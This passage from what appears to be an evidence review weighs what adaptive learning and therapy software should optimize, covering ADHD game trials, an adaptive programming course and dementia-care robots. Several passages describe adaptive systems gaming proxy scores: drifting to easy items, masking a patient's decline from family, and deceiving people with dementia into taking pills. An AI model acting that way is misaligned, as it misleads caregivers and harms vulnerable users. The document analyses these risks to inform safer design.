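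Chung and colleagues ran a much larger trial at ten high schools in Taipei, where students took a five-month programming course with a chatbot based on a large language model. Half the students got practice problems in a fixed order, from easy to hard. For the others, a program set the difficulty of each new problem. It estimated each student's mastery from several kinds of evidence, including how many serious attempts a problem had taken and how well the student had used the chatbot. It then simulated many possible sequences of problems and picked the first step of the one with the best predicted result.

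At the end of the trial, 770 students took a written exam without digital devices. Students with adaptive practice scored 0.15 standard deviations higher than the other group, enough to move a student from the 50th percentile to about the 56th. Beginners gained 0.215 standard deviations, while students who already knew some programming gained almost nothing. Because both groups had the same chatbot, the trial shows that choosing problems well can help, but it doesn't show whether the chatbot helped.

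This is the best recent evidence in favour of pursuing an in-program estimate. The program never trained on the exam, so the exam was a held-out measure, and scores on it still improved. Several features probably made the estimate safer to pursue. The program controlled only the difficulty of the problems, and teaching assistants had checked every problem. All students also had to do at least two medium, two hard and two very hard problems in each module, so the program couldn't raise the estimate by serving only easy ones.

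The students with adaptive practice spent more time on the platform and made more attempts, but completed about the same number of problems. A statistical analysis linked almost all of the exam gain to this extra effort. The study did not randomize effort, so the link may not be causal. The maths-game bandits, by contrast, optimized engagement directly.

Evidence on AI in schools is growing quickly from a small base. The March 2026 edition of *The Evidence Base on AI in K-12*, from Stanford University's AI Hub for Education, found only 20 papers in the hub's collection that could reliably show cause and effect. It reported that students often do better while they have AI, but that the gains can weaken or disappear when they are tested without it. Bastani and colleagues found the same pattern.

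The collection had grown to 1,686 papers by the end of June, according to Walker, Fesler and colleagues. The AI Hub for Education's *The Evidence Base on AI in K-12* (2026), published in November, counted 52 causal papers. Five of the new studies looked at students using AI in American schools, while the earlier edition had found no such studies. The AI Hub still calls the evidence sparse and warns against generalizing the findings to American schools as a whole.

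### Children under eight

Very little of this evidence concerns young children. The participants were Amazon employees, undergraduates and high-school students, apart from the German pupils, whose average age was eight and a half. Chris Agnew of Stanford says in Getting Down to Facts' *Q&A* that there is very little research on AI in early childhood and a lot on students after high school. Riedmann and colleagues do cite an experiment in which an agent that used reinforcement learning to adapt its behavior helped children learn more words than the alternatives did, and researchers have also built robots that respond to a child's emotions. But these experiments are small and don't establish what a commercial app should optimize over years of use.

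The methods don't transfer easily to preschoolers, either. Some activities in Bassen and colleagues' course asked learners whether they had fully understood, and the program used their replies to choose what came next. That makes little sense for preschoolers, who are poor judges of their own learning. The Taipei students had a reason to try hard on the exam, because they were working towards a certificate they could use in university applications, but a four-year-old may point at the wrong picture because she likes it better.

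The most defensible objective for the picture-word app is the number of words a child knows a few weeks later, when tested with new pictures by a different adult, minus any words she knew before and has lost. The adult should show at least four pictures at a time to limit lucky guesses, and should also test the children who stopped using the app. This score is much harder to raise by accident than the number of correct taps, but it is slow to collect because each child supplies only one, after several weeks. A simple trial needs about 700 children in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting a benefit as large as the one in Taipei.

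An app can't tune itself every night on a measure like that. It could compare two or three versions a year, all written by people who know how children learn words, and use knowledge tracing in between to decide which word comes next. Within a version, the policy should not control the number of pictures, the hints or the celebrations, because these can raise correct taps without teaching the child anything.

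## Do better test scores in digital treatment trials mean a better daily life?

For the picture-word app, a test with new pictures and a new adult comes close to measuring the true outcome, because a child who passes it knows the word. Tests of medical software are often further from the outcome that matters. A digital therapeutic is software that a company offers as a treatment for a medical condition and tests in clinical trials. Many digital therapeutics for children are games for attention-deficit/hyperactivity disorder (ADHD), in which inattention, restlessness or impulsiveness disrupts school, friendships and family life. Parents who try such a game want their child to finish her homework or wait her turn, and a better score on a computer test matters to them mainly as a sign that she is improving at these things.

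Researchers distinguish near transfer, which is improvement on tasks that resemble the training, from far transfer, which is improvement on tasks that don't resemble it or in daily life. If a girl plays a reaction game and then does better on a reaction test, that is near transfer, and if she also listens better in class, that is far transfer.

### A game that adjusts to each child

The most prominent of these games is AKL-T01, which the Boston company Akili Interactive sold as EndeavorRx. The child tilts a tablet to steer a character along a course while tapping the screen whenever a particular target appears among other objects. *Enhancing neural markers of attention in children with ADHD* (Gallen, Anguera and colleagues, 2021) compares the tapping to a go/no-go task, a laboratory exercise in which people respond to one kind of signal and hold back for all others. Children play five short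 "missions" a day, five days a week, for four weeks.

A staircase algorithm sets the difficulty, according to Stamatis, Farlow and colleagues (2024), in *Two single arm trials of AKL-T01, a digital therapeutic for adolescents*. Staircases make a task harder after successes and easier after failures. Akili's own rule is proprietary, but a common one goes up a level after two successes in a row and down a level after one failure. If p is the child's chance of success at a given level, the chance of two successes in a row is p². The difficulty settles where a move up is as likely as a move down:

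p² = 1/2, so p ≈ 0.71

A skilled child and a struggling child will both succeed about 71% of the time, but at different difficulty levels. The program therefore can't improve its figures by making the task easy, as the picture-word app could with its two-picture screen. It also has few options to search, because a staircase changes only the difficulty. But the rule uses just the child's performance in the game, so it would work as intended even if the child got better at steering and tapping and nothing changed at school.

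A staircase also makes failure routine, which may explain the game's most common side effect, a lower tolerance for frustration. In the main trial, this affected 5 of the 180 children who played AKL-T01 and none of the 168 who played a word game. In a later study, it affected 27 of 206 children, three of whom stopped playing because of it.

### The main trial

*A novel digital intervention for actively reducing severity of paediatric ADHD (STARS-ADHD)* (2020) reports a trial that Akili sponsored at 20 American research institutions. The investigators recruited 348 children aged eight to twelve who had ADHD, took no medication for it and scored poorly on the Test of Variables of Attention (TOVA), a computerized test. They randomly assigned 180 children to play AKL-T01 and 168 to play the word game, for about 25 minutes a day. The trial was double-blind, meaning that neither the families nor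 the investigators who assessed the children were supposed to know which game was the treatment.

After four weeks, the average TOVA score had risen by 0.93 with AKL-T01 and by 0.03 with the word game (p = 0.006). The gap is about 0.29 standard deviations, which most researchers would call small.

The investigators also collected ratings of how the children were doing. EndeavorOTC's *STARS-ADHD Pivotal Study*, on a website for a later version of the game, lists ratings of ADHD symptoms, impairment, and working memory and self-control in everyday life, along with a clinician's overall impression. PMDA's *Review Report* (2025), the Japanese medical device regulator's assessment of a local version of the game, gives the symptom results for both groups.

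| Average change after four weeks | AKL-T01 | Word game |
|---|---|---|
| TOVA score (higher is better) | +0.93 | +0.03 |
| All ADHD symptoms (lower is better) | −6.2 | −5.7 |
| Inattention | −3.6 | −3.2 |
| Hyperactivity and impulsivity | −2.6 | −2.5 |

The symptom scale runs from 0 to 54, and the children who played AKL-T01 started at about 39. Their total score improved by half a point more than that of the children who played the word game. A rough calculation from the reported spread of scores gives a 95% range for this difference, from 2.2 points in favor of AKL-T01 to 1.2 points against it. The trial can't rule out a small benefit, but a large one is very unlikely. Kollins, Childress and colleagues (2021) acknowledge in *Effectiveness of a digital therapeutic as adjunct to treatment with medication* that the difference on the impairment scale favored AKL-T01 but was not statistically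 significant (p = 0.09).

Still, Kollins and colleagues report that 56% of parents and 73% of children in STARS-ADHD thought playing had improved the child's attention. These opinions are weak evidence that the treatment worked, because the children who played the word game also improved by nearly six points. Families usually join a trial when things are going badly, and things then tend to get better anyway. Parents also hope the treatment will work, which can affect how they describe the week to a clinician.

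### How closely the test resembles the game

Gallen and colleagues used a test much like the TOVA. For 22 minutes, a white square repeatedly appears near the top or bottom of a screen. The child presses a button when it is at the top and does nothing when it is at the bottom. In one part of the test, only 22% of the squares appear at the top, so the child must stay alert through long dull stretches. In the other part, 77% do, so she must stop herself from pressing out of habit.

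Schultz, Evans and colleagues (2025), in *A systematic review and content analysis of serious video games for children*, classified the exercises in 22 games for ADHD. They found two in EndeavorRx, the go/no-go task and the continuous performance task, in which people watch a long stream of signals for targets. The TOVA is also a continuous performance test with a go/no-go rule. So one group of children spent four weeks practising tapping for some objects and ignoring others, and then took a test that required them to do much the same with squares.

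The control group played a word game that targeted mental abilities AKL-T01 does not, according to the developers' supplement, *Testing a Digital Therapeutic for ADHD*. The word game is a reasonable control for expectation, because both groups had a game and a reason to hope it would help, but a poor control for practice, because only the AKL-T01 group had rehearsed the skill being tested.

The game doesn't adapt to TOVA scores, so the TOVA is a held-out measure, but a held-out measure can still be too similar to the training. The picture-word app would have the same problem if its final test used new pictures but kept the same layout, voice and celebrations.

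Near transfer is still a real result. The TOVA has none of the game's aliens, steering or rewards, and doing better on such a boring task may take more than fast reactions. The danger would grow if Akili tuned the game to raise TOVA scores. The easiest way to do that is probably to make the game more like the TOVA, which would make the score a worse guide to attention elsewhere.

### What blinding removes

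AKL-T01 has had more impressive results in studies where everyone knows who is getting the treatment. In STARS-Adjunct, reported by Kollins and colleagues, 206 children aged eight to fourteen played the game for four weeks, paused for four and played for another four. Of these, 130 took stimulant medication throughout and 76 took no ADHD medication. After the first four weeks, impairment had fallen significantly in both groups and symptom scores had fallen by an average of 6.6 points. But every child played the game, so there was no comparison group. Kollins and colleagues say that they can't rule out placebo effects and that the study isn't evidence of efficacy. They argue that the results are reassuring because they are similar to those of STARS-ADHD. The results are also similar to those of the word game, after which symptom scores fell by 5.7 points.

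In two trials without comparison groups, Stamatis and colleagues found that average TOVA scores rose by 2.6 points in 146 adolescents and 6.5 points in 153 adults, roughly three and seven times the rise in the younger children. The researchers had mostly admitted people with poor scores, who tend to score better the next time by chance. STARS-ADHD selected children in the same way, and the scores of those given the word game hardly moved, which suggests that chance explains little of the gain in children of eight to twelve. But adults who volunteer for a treatment may try harder on the second test, and a third of the adults left the study early.

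Two Japanese trials by the drug company Shionogi, both described in PMDA's report, show how blinding can change the measured effect of the same game. In the first, 108 children aged 6 to 17 played the Japanese version for six weeks, and 107 used an app with only one of its two tasks, either steering or tapping, at a fixed difficulty. The trial was double-blind and is the closest anyone has come to testing the adaptive part of the game. Symptom scores fell by 7.2 points with the full game and 6.3 with the simple app, a difference that could easily be due to chance (p = 0.21). So could the difference in inattention alone (p = 0.175).

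Shionogi argued that the simple app may have been a treatment too, since research suggests that even finger tapping activates the frontal part of the brain. It said it couldn't design a good sham, and it dropped blinding from the second trial. In that trial, 109 children received the game along with their usual psychological and practical support, and 55 received the support alone. Physicians' ratings fell by 7.0 points with the game and 2.5 points without it (p < 0.0001).

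Teachers' ratings of the children fell by 0.7 points with the game and did not fall without it (p = 0.50). The 95% range for the difference, from 2.8 points in favor of the game to 1.4 against, excludes the 4.6-point benefit that the physicians saw. The teachers may have known who was playing, but they saw the children in a classroom and hadn't supervised weeks of daily sessions. PMDA called the physicians' and teachers' results consistent because both favored the game, which seems generous.

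Shionogi also compared its result with drug trials, in which placebos had lowered inattention scores by 0.5 to 3.2 points. The game lowered them by about 4.5, which Shionogi took as a sign of a real effect. But the simple app in the first trial lowered them by 3.9, which is also above that range. Either steering alone and tapping alone are treatments, or a game produces a bigger placebo effect than a pill. The second explanation seems more likely, because a game takes 25 minutes of a family's day and a pill takes a few seconds.

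PMDA accepted that placebo effects might explain some of the improvement, but concluded that Shionogi had shown the game to be effective. In early 2025 it supported approving the game for use alongside other treatment. It also warned about addiction, because nobody had studied use beyond twelve weeks. The children in the second trial showed little sign of addiction. When asked after six weeks, 11% said they wanted to play for longer.

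### Clearance in the United States

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) cleared EndeavorRx on 15 June 2020. Mezher (2020) reported in *First video game-based treatment gets go ahead from FDA* that it was the first game-based treatment the agency had permitted. The FDA (2020) said that it had reviewed data on more than 600 children, including TOVA scores and measures of school performance, and that no serious side effects had occurred.

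The clearance covers improvement in attention "as measured by computer-based testing" and states that patients "may not display benefits in typical behavioral symptoms, such as hyperactivity". It also presents the game as one part of a program that may include medication, therapy or educational support. A parent who reads all of this will get an accurate idea of the evidence. Michelle Colder Carras, a Johns Hopkins researcher unconnected with Akili, similarly cautioned in PsychiatryOnline that the FDA's benchmarks for marketing differ from what doctors and parents might consider clinically important.

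The test that the FDA accepted as a proxy when it authorized EndeavorRx can become the standard that other games aim for. EndeavorRx went through a route for new kinds of low- to moderate-risk devices, and an official FDA notice explains that later products can gain clearance by showing that they are substantially equivalent to it. Stamatis and colleagues designed their two trials to support this kind of clearance, which is why the trials had no comparison group. In December 2023 the FDA extended EndeavorRx's age range from 8–12 to 8–17.

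Some later products have met a higher standard. Innolitics' *K243729* (2025), a summary of FDA records, describes a game for adults from Lumos Labs that the agency cleared in June 2025. A nine-week trial compared the game with a sham in 560 adults. TOVA scores improved by 0.78 points more with the game than with the sham (p = 0.015), and clinicians' overall impressions also improved more (p = 0.009).

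Virtual Therapeutics bought Akili in 2024, and PMDA's report lists Akili at the new owner's address. PMDA looked for American reports of problems with EndeavorRx and found only one, a complaint that it didn't work.

### New trials in 2026

The strongest evidence that a game of this kind can change behavior comes from South Korea. In *Multicenter randomized trial of a digital therapeutic game for executive function*, Lee, Lim and colleagues (2026) tested STAR RUCKUS on 122 children aged six to twelve. The child drives while doing an adaptive N-back task, deciding whether each new item matches the one shown a set number of steps earlier. The control group played a game that looked the same but involved only driving. After four weeks, psychiatrists who didn't know which version each child had played rated the children's symptoms. Scores fell by 7.5 points with the full game and 3.9 with driving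 only (p = 0.009). They fell by at least 30% in 44% of the children who played the full game and 21% of those who only drove.

The table compares this trial with the earlier ones. The symptom scales are similar, with 18 items each, but the trials differ in length and in the children recruited.

| Trial | Comparison | Blinded | Change with game | Change in comparison group |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| STARS-ADHD | Word game | Yes | −6.2 | −5.7 |
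| Japan, first trial | One task, fixed difficulty | Yes | −7.2 | −6.3 |
| South Korea | Driving only | Yes | −7.5 | −3.9 |
| Japan, second trial | Usual support | No | −7.0 | −2.5 |
| STARS-Adjunct | None | No | −6.6 | – |

In all five trials, the children who played the full game improved by about the same amount, but the comparison groups differed. The Korean result depends largely on why the driving-only children improved less than the comparison children who used the word game or the simple Japanese app. The N-back task may work while driving does nothing, or driving alone may have been less convincing as a treatment, although both groups completed about 91% of their sessions. The coordinators who handed out the devices also knew which version each family was getting. Some of the researchers work for the company behind the game, and nobody followed the children after the four weeks. By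 a rough calculation, the benefit could be anywhere from 0.6 to 6.5 points, so a second trial by an independent group would be very useful.

The Korean children also took computerized tests of attention and self-control. They did somewhat better than the control group on two of them, but neither difference remained significant after Lee and colleagues corrected for the number of tests. The pattern was the reverse in STARS-ADHD, where test scores improved but the ratings didn't.

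In a smaller Korean study, *Association Between Task Difficulty Regulation in Game-Based Digital Therapeutics*, Kim, Kim and colleagues (2026) analysed data from 35 children aged 6 to 13 who had trained for four weeks with Neuro-World, a set of five tasks. The program raised the difficulty, on a scale from 1 to 20, after a run of correct answers and lowered it after a run of wrong ones. A lower average level on three of the tasks was associated with a greater improvement in symptoms, and a falling level over the weeks was associated with less hyperactivity and impulsivity.

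Kim and colleagues interpret this as evidence that children benefit from steady difficulty suited to each child. The data can't establish that, because the program set each child's level according to her performance, and the children at low levels may have been going to improve anyway. Fifteen measures of difficulty and three symptom scores also allow 45 comparisons, about two of which would look significant by chance, and the researchers didn't correct for this. Still, nothing in the study suggests that the level a child reaches in a game is a good measure of how she is doing, so a developer who tuned Neuro-World to get children to higher levels would have no evidence that this helped them.

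### How often far transfer appears

Reviews of many games had similar results to the Japanese trials. Schultz and colleagues gathered 37 influential studies and calculated effects on parents' ratings of ADHD symptoms for 16 games. The effects ranged from −0.55 to 1.26 standard deviations, and the largest came from the studies with the highest risk of bias. The risk was usually high because parents knew which treatment their child was getting. In the few studies that kept parents from knowing, the effects were fairly small and none was significant.

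In the game Braingame Brian, the player invents machines to solve problems. In a 2012 trial that compared the game with a waiting list, parents' ratings of inattention improved by 1.15 standard deviations more with the game. In a 2015 trial that compared it with a placebo version, the difference was 0.23 standard deviations.

This review's lowest effect, −0.55 for hyperactivity in STARS-ADHD, needs correcting. It would mean that AKL-T01 did clearly worse than the word game, but PMDA's figures for the same outcome are −2.6 and −2.5, so the true difference is close to zero.

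The latest meta-analysis, *Effect of Digital Technology–Based Interventions on Core Symptoms and Cognitive Function* (Wang, Qin and colleagues, 2026), appeared in October and covers 37 randomized trials with 2,149 children. It reports that digital treatments improve ADHD symptoms by 0.26 standard deviations and cognitive function by 0.24. Games improved symptoms most, by 0.68, though with a very wide range of uncertainty. The results behind these averages differ sharply by type of control and type of measurement.

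| Average effect, in standard deviations | ADHD symptoms | Cognitive function |
|---|---|---|
| Compared with a waiting list or nothing | 0.45 | 0.07 |
| Compared with usual treatment | 0.17 | 0.47 |
| Compared with another activity | −0.10 | 0.19 |
| Ratings by parents or teachers | 0.29 | 0.12 |
| Objective tests | −0.03 | 0.23 |

When the control group also had something to do, symptoms showed no benefit, but cognitive function still improved. That is what one would expect if training mostly produces near transfer and hope produces much of the rest. (Wang and colleagues' discussion gives 0.17 instead of −0.10 for symptoms in these trials, apparently taken from the row above.)

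The split isn't conclusive, because each row combines different trials of different treatments. Cognitive effects were much larger against usual treatment than against a waiting list, which wouldn't happen if only expectation varied. The 11 trials with the lowest risk of bias also showed a small benefit for symptoms (0.19), so the average effect on daily behavior may be slightly above zero. The Korean trial of STAR RUCKUS is too recent to be among those 11.

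Games for other groups of children have produced similar results. *The effectiveness of serious games for training of attention and executive functions* (Tommasi, Spinelli and colleagues, 2026) reviews controlled studies of schoolchildren, including children with autism or intellectual disabilities, but only nine studies qualified. The children improved mainly on tasks similar to the training, and evidence of benefits in other skills or over a longer period was limited. Research on younger children is even scarcer. The youngest group in Schultz and colleagues' review, 51 children aged five to seven, used either the memory trainer Cogmed or an easier version of it, and parents' ratings didn't differ significantly between the two.

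### Is a better attention score worth having in itself?

The developers of AKL-T01 have a serious argument for using the TOVA. A computer scores it, so a hopeful parent can't raise the result. *Testing a Digital Therapeutic for ADHD* cites three double-blind trials of AKL-T01 and similar treatments in which the control groups' TOVA scores stayed the same or got slightly worse. Kollins and colleagues add that poor attention is associated with trouble at school and in social life. If inattention causes much of the harm in ADHD, an objective improvement in attention is a benefit, even if four weeks is too short for anyone at home to notice it.

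Expectation probably doesn't explain the TOVA result in STARS-ADHD, because the test is scored objectively, but it is harder to rule out for most ratings in this field. An objective score doesn't rule out practice, though, which could also explain the result.

The second part assumes that raising the score will also bring the other benefits. Schultz and colleagues think most ADHD games fail here. Children with ADHD tend to do badly on laboratory tests and to struggle at school, but the problems measured by the tests may not cause the struggles at school. Both may have a common cause, a problem medical researchers know from surrogate endpoints.

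Even if the link is causal, it may be too weak to matter. Suppose TOVA scores and symptoms have a correlation of 0.3, a number invented for illustration, and the correlation is entirely causal. The gain of 0.29 standard deviations on the test would then improve symptoms by about 0.09 standard deviations, or 0.7 points on the 54-point scale, which is too little for a parent to notice. STARS-ADHD found a difference of 0.5 points, which is also too small to notice and is compatible with either this effect or no effect.

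Test scores and symptoms can be only loosely connected, as in Stamatis and colleagues' study of adolescents. By the researchers' own thresholds, 61% responded to the treatment on the TOVA, but only 27% had a drop of at least 30% in symptoms. The Lumos trial, in adults, is better news for the developers because both test scores and clinicians' impressions improved more than with a sham. The ADHD studies described here offer no controlled evidence on whether better attention scores in children lead to better schoolwork a year later, which would take a longer trial to find out.

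An adaptive system can therefore reasonably use a staircase to set the difficulty from minute to minute, but it shouldn't choose which version of the game a child gets based on the level she reaches or her score on a test that resembles the game. Ratings from people who see her in daily life are a better basis for that choice, if those people don't know which version she is playing. This is easier to arrange when a company compares two versions of a game, rather than a game with nothing, because every family then gets something that looks like the treatment. But to have an 80% chance of detecting a benefit of 0.2 standard deviations, the company would need about 390 children in each group, more than twice as many as in STARS-ADHD.

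## What should a system aim at when the user has dementia or another cognitive impairment?

The ADHD trials looked for improvement, which is reasonable to hope for in a child who is still growing. The woman with the music tablet has an illness that gets worse, so she will probably remember less next year than she does now, even if the tablet helps her a lot. Valentine, Šabanović and colleagues (2026), in *From Long-Term HRI to Dementia Care*, a review of robots that adapt to older users, point out that tests before and after an intervention would probably always show a decline in such a person.

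Suppose a woman with dementia would lose three points in a year on a memory test without a tablet program, and loses two with it. The program has prevented the loss of one point, but its records show only the two-point decline. A clinical trial can measure the benefit by using a comparison group, but a program that adapts to one woman has nothing to compare her with. A company with thousands of users can average their results, but that average improves whenever the people who are declining fastest stop using the product.

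### How easier tasks hide decline

Success within a session is a more achievable objective, but it can hide the illness from the people who need to know about it. Suppose the tablet also offers a quiz in which the woman hears an old song and picks the singer from a list. Shorter lists and more famous singers make it easier. Let a be her ability and d the difficulty, on an invented scale:

chance of a right answer = 1 / (1 + e^−(a − d))

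An adaptive quiz lowers d as she declines, to keep her at about 65% right. A fixed quiz stays at d = 2.

| Month | Ability a | Adaptive difficulty d | Right answers, adaptive quiz | Right answers, fixed quiz |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3.0 | 2.4 | 65% | 73% |
| 6 | 2.4 | 1.8 | 65% | 60% |
| 12 | 1.8 | 1.2 | 65% | 45% |
| 18 | 1.2 | 0.6 | 65% | 31% |

If her husband sees only the adaptive score, he will think nothing has changed. A policy rewarded for right answers would mislead him even more, because it would drift towards the easiest questions. If it reached d = 0 by month 18, she would get 77% right, a rise of 12 points, even though her result on the fixed quiz had fallen by more than half.

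It still makes sense to adjust the difficulty, since a quiz she mostly fails would be miserable. But her decline now shows in the difficulty level, so the program has to report that level to her husband and her doctor. An occasional fixed test is even better. *Monitoring cognition in multiple sclerosis via adaptive smartphone games* (2026) describes games with an adaptive mode and a fixed mode. Players use the fixed mode only at the start and every six months, which limits how much they can improve through practice.

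### Slower decline: the ACTIVE trial

Slower decline is the most ambitious alternative to improvement. The best-known long experiment on it is ACTIVE, an American trial that recruited 2,802 people aged 65 and over in 1998 and 1999. The investigators excluded anyone who had significant cognitive problems or reported a diagnosis of Alzheimer's disease, so the trial is about delaying dementia in healthy people, not caring for people who already have it.

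The investigators randomly assigned participants to four arms:

- *Speed training.* Participants identified objects that a computer showed for shorter and shorter times, often while dividing their attention.
- *Memory training.* Trainers taught techniques for remembering things.
- *Reasoning training.* Trainers taught ways to solve problems that follow a pattern.
- *Control.* Participants had no training and no contact with trainers.

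Only the speed training adapted to the user. According to *Does Cognitive Training Reduce Falls across Ten Years?*, a person's score on each task was the shortest display time at which they were right 75% of the time. This avoids the problem with the song quiz because the score is the level of difficulty rather than the share of right answers.

Each training arm offered ten sessions over five or six weeks. The investigators then randomly chose some of the people who had completed at least eight sessions and offered them up to four booster sessions about one year after the start and up to four more about three years after the start.

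*Impact of cognitive training on claims-based diagnosed dementia over 20 years* (Coe, Miller and colleagues, 2026) followed 2,021 of the participants through the records of Medicare, the American public health insurance for older people. The hazard ratio compares the rate of new dementia diagnoses with the rate in the control group, so 0.75 means a rate a quarter lower.

| Group | People | Diagnosed within 20 years | Hazard ratio (95% range) |
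|---|---|---|---|
| Control | 491 | 48.7% | – |
| Speed, whole arm | 512 | 43.6% | 0.87 (0.72–1.05) |
| Speed with boosters | 264 | 39.8% | 0.75 (0.59–0.95) |
| Speed without boosters | 201 | 45.8% | 1.01 (0.81–1.27) |
| Reasoning with boosters | 264 | 45.1% | 0.83 (0.66–1.04) |
| Memory with boosters | 271 | 45.4% | 0.86 (0.68–1.07) |

The evidence for a quarter fewer diagnoses per year is weaker than that number suggests, though such a reduction after at most 18 sessions would be remarkable. The speed-training group as a whole did not differ significantly from the control group. The booster group included only people who had stuck with the training, while the control group also included people who would have dropped out. It is fairer to compare speed-trained people who got boosters with those who were eligible but didn't get them, because boosters were assigned at random. That comparison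 gives a hazard ratio of 0.81, with a range of 0.66 to 1.00, which is borderline. One of the researchers also owns stock in the company that sells the training.

The trial provides even less evidence about whether adaptation helped. It never compared adaptive speed training with a fixed version, and speed training differed from the other two kinds in several other ways. Reasoning training with boosters did almost as well. Its hazard ratio was 0.79, with a range of 0.63 to 0.98, before Coe and colleagues adjusted for differences in age, health and other factors, so their statement that reasoning training was not significant in any analysis is not quite right. Valentine and colleagues cite an earlier ACTIVE result as evidence that adaptive training beat the non-adaptive kinds, but the trial's design can't separate the effect of adaptation from the effects of the other differences.

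The diagnoses are a good held-out measure because doctors made them outside the trial, but no program can adjust itself using a result that takes 20 years to arrive.

### Training people who already have an impairment

Mild cognitive impairment is a measurable loss of memory or thinking that leaves daily life mostly intact. It often comes before dementia. A research group in Erlangen, Germany, has tested an adaptive training program for it twice, with different results.

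*Individualised computerised cognitive training (iCCT) for community-dwelling people with mild cognitive impairment* (Graessel, Jank and colleagues, 2024) compared an adaptive training program with a basic one in 89 people over six months. The adaptive program predicts how likely a person is to succeed at each exercise and level, and starts them at the hardest level they will probably manage, using a cut-off of 65%. Scores on a 30-point test of thinking rose by 2.2 points with the adaptive program and 0.9 with the basic one (p = 0.029).

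The larger trial, *Computerised cognitive training combined with nutritional counseling in mild cognitive impairment* (Scheuermann, Graessel and colleagues, November 2026), randomized 270 people, 228 of whom took the final test. All participants also received dietary advice. Scores rose by about 2.1 points with either program. A rough calculation from the reported spread puts the extra benefit of the adaptive version between minus 0.7 and plus 0.7 points, which excludes the 1.3-point advantage in the first trial.

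As in the ADHD trials, the adaptive program's users improved by about the same amount both times, but the comparison group changed. The diet advice may have helped everyone so much that the choice of program no longer mattered, or the first result may have been partly luck. Neither trial isolates the effect of adaptation, because the basic program also had fewer and simpler exercises than the adaptive program's ten.

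Scheuermann and colleagues also report that 55% of participants no longer scored in the impaired range after six months. This may not reflect recovery, because the study had no untreated group and admitted only people with low scores, some of whom would have scored higher the second time by chance.

### Independence in daily tasks

Independence is a suitable aim for people in the early and middle stages of dementia, who can still do many things with a little help. In *Integrating Reinforcement Learning and AI Agents for Adaptive Robotic Interaction and Assistance*, Yuan, Hasnaeen and colleagues (2025) trained a simulated robot carer by rewarding it when a simulated person with dementia was in a good mood and finished tasks such as shopping with as little help as possible. At each step the robot could do nothing, encourage the person, or give a hint ("Is there anything missing?") or an instruction.

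The penalty for helping matters because of how the simulated person responds. A confused person stays confused 60% of the time after a hint, but only 5% of the time after an instruction. The researchers assumed these numbers, but if real people respond at all similarly, a robot rewarded only for finished shopping will give instructions throughout. If the penalty is too high, the robot will stand by while the person struggles. The right penalty also changes as the illness advances, and somebody has to notice when it does.

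### Comfort and company

Comfort is easier to pursue late in the illness, but it depends heavily on the details of the score. Zhao, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Causal Reinforcement Learning based Agent-Patient Interaction with Clinical Domain Knowledge*, published theirs in full. Their robot prompts people with dementia to talk about old memories, and after each round its policy collects points:

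| What happens | Points |
|---|---|
| No reply | −2 |
| Relevant reply to an easy prompt | 0.75 |
| Off-topic reply to a difficult prompt | 1.75 |
| Relevant reply to a difficult prompt | 3 |
| Positive, neutral or negative emotion | 2, 1 or −3 |
| Not confused, or confused | 2 or −2.5 |
| Session ends early | −200 |

Rewarding difficult prompts more stops the policy from making every prompt easy. It also means an off-topic answer to a hard question earns a higher reward than a good answer to an easy one, as long as the person seems content.

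The system loses 7.5 points for each round in which the person is silent, unhappy and confused. The learning method counts each later round 5% less than the one before, so the system loses about 138 points for fifty such rounds in a row, but 200 at once if the session ends early. If an early end includes the person asking to stop, the system is penalized less for keeping her there in distress than for letting her leave. Under a hand-written rule, the system offers her a choice when distress or confusion persists, which reduces the problem. Zhao and colleagues have tested the policy only on simulated patients.

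Trials of robots provide stronger evidence of improved comfort than of improved cognition. According to Valentine and colleagues, a meta-analysis of 66 studies found no clear benefit for thinking or quality of life in people with dementia. A second meta-analysis, of 15 randomized trials, found no effect on thinking but did find less agitation and anxiety. In a trial with 415 participants, the robotic seal PARO improved engagement, but it was only slightly better than a plush toy.

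Little of this benefit comes from adaptation. Valentine and colleagues cite a meta-analysis of 14 randomized trials in care homes, none of which personalized the robot. Their own review found no published system that follows a person's decline from session to session and adapts to it. In one system that prompts people through handwashing, for example, somebody sets the severity of the impairment at the start. The trials of personalized music described earlier are too small to show whether personalization helps.

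Contact with other people is the hardest of these aims to measure from a usage log. In a study that aimed to increase older adults' contact with other people, participants had Jibo, a small home robot, in their homes for up to a year and used it less as the months passed. They may have got bored with it. But if a robot prompts a woman to phone her sister and the two start talking every day, she may also use the robot less, and a system that optimizes minutes of use would score that as a failure.

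A system's aim should change as the illness progresses. Valentine and colleagues cite research finding that structured prompts suit people early on and companionship suits them in later stages, but nobody has worked out how a system should move from one to the other. *An Edge-Host-Cloud Architecture for Robot-Agnostic, Caregiver-in-the-Loop Personalized Cognitive Exercise* (2026) describes a robot system for cognitive exercise that leaves more of the decision to caregivers, who guide the choice of content.

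Intellectual disability calls for a different default objective, because it usually isn't progressive. An adult learning to use a bus timetable can reasonably expect to get better at it, so lasting skill in daily life is a fair objective. There is little evidence on adaptive software for this group too, and the review of training games described earlier covered only schoolchildren. People with Down's syndrome have a high risk of Alzheimer's disease, so an objective that suits one of them at 25 may need to change by 50.

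### The risks of personalizing a robot

Even a well-chosen aim can lead to harm when a machine learns a great deal about a person who can't check what it does. *Somebody That I Used to Know* (Kubota, Pourebadi and colleagues, 2021) describes four risks of personalizing robots for dementia care: unsafe mistakes, loss of autonomy, social isolation and manipulative design. It draws on earlier research and the team's own work with carers. The paper shows how these harms could happen but doesn't measure how often they do.

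Mistakes are likely because most learning methods treat a person's preferences and abilities as fixed. Many people with dementia become more confused and agitated late in the day, so a song that pleased the woman at noon may upset her at dusk. A new system also has to try things out to learn what she likes, and some of those trials may distress her. Software that analyzes faces is markedly less accurate for people with dementia than for other older adults, so a tablet that judged comfort from facial expressions would be less reliable for her.

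A person with dementia may not recognize that a robot's errors are the robot's fault. Kubota and colleagues warn that a robot that fails to adapt can lower a person's confidence in her own mental abilities. It might also give health advice that ignores another illness she has. A carer could catch such errors, but carers are often overworked, and supervising a robot adds to their work.

Deception can happen without anyone intending it. A person with dementia may mistake a robot for a human being, especially if it has a relative's face or voice. Some carers have suggested using a familiar face or voice in this way to coax people into taking medicine or going back to bed. Human carers deceive people too, often out of kindness. One let a retired accountant believe that she was still working, doing the accounts for the organization that was caring for her. Scholars disagree about whether such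 deception is acceptable. An adaptive system scored on calm evenings or swallowed pills would be rewarded just as much for getting them by deception.

Optimizing for comfort could similarly reduce human contact. A robot that learns exactly what a woman enjoys may become easier company than her family, and her carers may feel able to leave her alone with it for longer. Her visitors could come less often while every measurement of her comfort still looks good. Taking the robot away later could then distress her.

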